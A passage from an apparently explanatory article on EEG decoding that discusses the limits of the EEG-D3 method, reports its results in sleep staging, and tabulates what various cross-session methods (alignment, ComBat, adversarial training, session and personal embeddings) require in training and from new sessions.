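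The ordinary networks had scored higher before the switch, so discarding components lowers the score when the artefacts are still present. The test also favours EEG-D3 somewhat, since the researchers recognised the motor components partly by their weak response in control trials. Researchers have to select the components by hand, which assumes that they already know what the genuine signal looks like. The method failed to separate left-hand from right-hand movements, because the difference does not help to locate a window within a trial.

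Ludwig and colleagues also applied EEG-D3 to sleep, using 15-minute stretches of a single night as the time bins. Slow drift predicts the bin in that design, so the protection from step 1 is missing. Even so, four of the five components correlated with a sleep stage, at 0.56 to 0.81. With one labelled example per stage, a classifier on these components was right 52% of the time, compared with 24% for a network trained from scratch. With all the labels, the two were about equally accurate.

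### What each method needs

All these methods need some record of which samples belong together. They differ more in what they require from a new session and in how labels must be distributed in the training data:

| Method | Known in training | From a new session | Labels within training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation, Euclidean alignment | Session | Some unlabelled data | Several classes, in similar proportions everywhere |
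| ComBat with the label in the model | Session and label | Labels, or an assumed label rate | Several classes in at least some sessions |
| Within-session reweighting | Session and label | Nothing | Every class in every session |
| Encoder or adapter per person | Person | Labelled calibration data | Several classes per person |
| Session embedding, as in POYO+ | Session | Labelled calibration data | Several classes per session |
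| Personal embedding, as in MEG-GPT | Person | Nothing, if discarded | None for the first stage |
| Adversarial training | Session or person | Nothing | Similar proportions, or a separate comparison for each label |
| Negatives from the same recording | Recording and matching stimulus | Nothing | Something that changes within the recording |
| EEG-D3 | Data set and timing of each trial | Nothing | The same sequence of events in every trial |

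"None" and the last two rows apply only to learning the features. The final classifier still needs labels, and it can learn a session shortcut from any trace of the session left in the features.
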